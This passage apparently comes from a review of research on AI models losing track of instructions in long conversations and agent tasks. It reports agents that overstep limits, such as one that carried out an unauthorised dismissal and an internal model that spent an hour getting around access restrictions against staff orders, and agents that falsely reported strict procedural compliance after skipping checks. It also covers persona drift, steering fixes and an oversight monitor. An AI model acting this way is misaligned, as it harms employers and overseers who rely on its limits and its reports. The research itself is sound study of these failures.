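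The conflict is clearer when a rule specifies whose requests count. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks using spreadsheets and simulated email, chat and calendars. Each task was governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, the handbook forbids dismissing an employee without written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice president who is not one of them emails an order for an immediate dismissal. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every trial the researchers examined.

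In this case, one short email outweighed a rule that settled the matter. Panavas and colleagues conclude more generally that a handbook's influence decays with distance, but they base this on reading failed runs and did not vary the distance. A direct test would place the vice president's email immediately after the rule in some runs and thousands of tokens later in others. Even the longest handbook has only about 79,000 tokens, so the agent probably did not fail for lack of access to the rule.

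OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar conflict. Staff told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public project it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the project's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access. It broke the staff's instruction by persistently pursuing the project's, not by drifting into aimless text.

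### Does the model adopt the course of the conversation?

Li and colleagues found that the chatbot stopped following its own system prompt and gradually began to follow the other chatbot's, which it had never seen. It must have picked up the behaviour from the other chatbot's messages, because the fading of its own prompt's influence would weaken its original behaviour but wouldn't make it adopt the other chatbot's.

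Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied a character that comes from training instead of a system prompt. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and recorded the models' average activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the models' normal replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie along this axis, the more the model is behaving as it normally does.

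They then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subject areas. The three models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The models had no system prompt, so fading attention to an instruction can't explain the difference. The number of turns can't explain it either, because the coding conversations could run for as many turns.

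The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the most recent message. That looks more like a reaction to recent text than a gradual drift. The two are hard to separate, however, because each user message responds to what the model wrote before. Researchers could separate them by ending very different conversations with the same message.

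The shift can also reverse. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary practical questions, and Qwen's activations returned to their normal range. When the user asked another harmful question, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. A rule that had faded would not have come back as the conversation grew longer.

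Leaving the usual character makes harmful replies more likely, though many other characters are harmless. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to keep the activations within their normal range. If $h$ is an activation, $v$ the axis (scaled to length 1) and $\tau$ a minimum value, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0).$$

If $h \cdot v$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 5, this adds $3v$. If $h \cdot v$ is above 5, nothing changes. Applying the method to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four general tests. Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations in which a distressed user was withdrawing from other people. The unmodified models had encouraged the withdrawal, while the modified ones suggested contact with others.

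Training may contribute to such drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) points out that developers reward models for agreeable replies, which may pull a model away from a character who is supposed to disagree.

### Reciting a rule while breaking it

Kruthof tested whether models could still recall their instructions as a conversation went on by asking them to restate the brief after each of the first five turns. Each request went into a separate copy of the conversation so that the answer couldn't serve as a reminder. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many of the same runs ended in a proposal that didn't respect the brief. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of pressure runs in which a model restated the brief correctly but went against it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

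Opus classed 91% of these cases as stretching a constraint, not breaking it. The shares depend heavily on the judge, and with GPT-5.4 they ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. But people who rated 109 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found violations more often in those written under pressure (36.6%) than in those written in a single turn (7.7%).

A model may therefore recall a rule correctly when asked about it and still not follow it. One possible reason is that a question about the rules directs the model to them, just as a question about Box 1 made CodeLlama gather that box's contents. A request for a more novel proposal doesn't mention the budget, so the model has to consider the budget without being reminded of it.

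That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents look up the rule and break it anyway. In one of the dismissal runs, GPT-5.5 searched for an authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead. Other agents skip the check. One handbook requires laboratory results less than six months old, and the file's name showed that it was a day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the file. It submitted the case and reported that it had acted "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Nearly every failed run ended with a similar assurance, often citing the sections the agent had violated. A model's fluent statement that it complied is therefore very weak evidence that it did.

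An agent passes one of these tasks only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have an average of 12.7 criteria. The best result in July 2026 was 36.2%, from Claude Fable 5. On Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page, Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 52.3%. An agent that had an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 52% of the tasks, so the leading agents may well follow most of a handbook. Allowing one failed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. But Panavas and colleagues found that the missed criterion was often an important control, such as a required approval.

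### Repetition and reminders

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Li and colleagues compared this with two ways of strengthening the system prompt's influence inside the model. The first, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The second amplifies the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt, much like context-aware decoding.

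All three methods can reduce a model's general ability, so the researchers compared them at settings that caused about the same small loss on a test of general knowledge. Amplifying the difference worked very well in the first round but not in extended conversations. Of the other two, split-softmax did better early on and repetition did better in later rounds, though repetition takes up a lot of the context window. These results don't identify the cause of the drift, because giving a rule more weight should help whether the rule's influence has faded or something else is competing with it.

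Reminders can also be saved for when the model stops following an instruction. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to keep to a word limit while later messages asked for conflicting changes of style. It exceeded the limit in the second and third turns, and a reminder in the fourth immediately brought it back under the limit. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit in every turn without a reminder.

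Reminders worked less consistently in Kruthof's experiment. Having models review the brief after the second and fourth turns reduced violations in some models but not others, and the proposals still became more complicated than the brief required. This makes sense if the models could already recite the brief, because a reminder would give them no new information. The reminder can repeat the rule later in the conversation, but the next message may again ask for something that conflicts with it.

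### Notes outside the conversation

When a conversation outgrows the context window, or risk builds up over several conversations, repeating the original instruction isn't enough. OpenAI's "safety summaries" are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so an occasional error may carry over into a later conversation.

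A model can keep accurate notes and still not follow them. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), a model keeps a running list of the user's constraints. A program can detect when the list contradicts itself, but if it checks only the list, it will miss answers that violate a consistent list. According to the title, this second failure dominates. The remedy would be to check each answer against the list.

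Stored notes can also interfere with the current task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories drew attention away from relevant context and changed how agents used their tools. Replacing words in the memories with synonyms reduced the drift only from 0.331 to 0.237, so most of the effect didn't depend on matching words. A defensive system prompt reduced the problem in GPT-5.4 but didn't remove it.

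### Training and outside checks

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After it trained the internal model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures. This fits the results on models that get lost in conversation, where training on the same kind of conversation also helped.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements and answers side questions without dropping the broader task. Earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. OpenAI gives no test result for its claim about Astra.

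*StateWise* (2026) describes a way to train and test this ability. In its conversations, the user adds, changes and withdraws constraints, and half of the conversations include an unrelated request before returning to the task. A conversation counts as successful only if every reply meets all the current constraints and none reverts to a withdrawn one. Repeating the original instructions would fail, because the user has changed some of them.

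For rules that must never be broken, Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcement outside the model. A program could block any dismissal that lacks an authorisation from the two named people, however persuasive the vice president's email is. But the program's designers have to anticipate the forbidden action, and some harmful plans consist of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows an agent's whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were low in severity.
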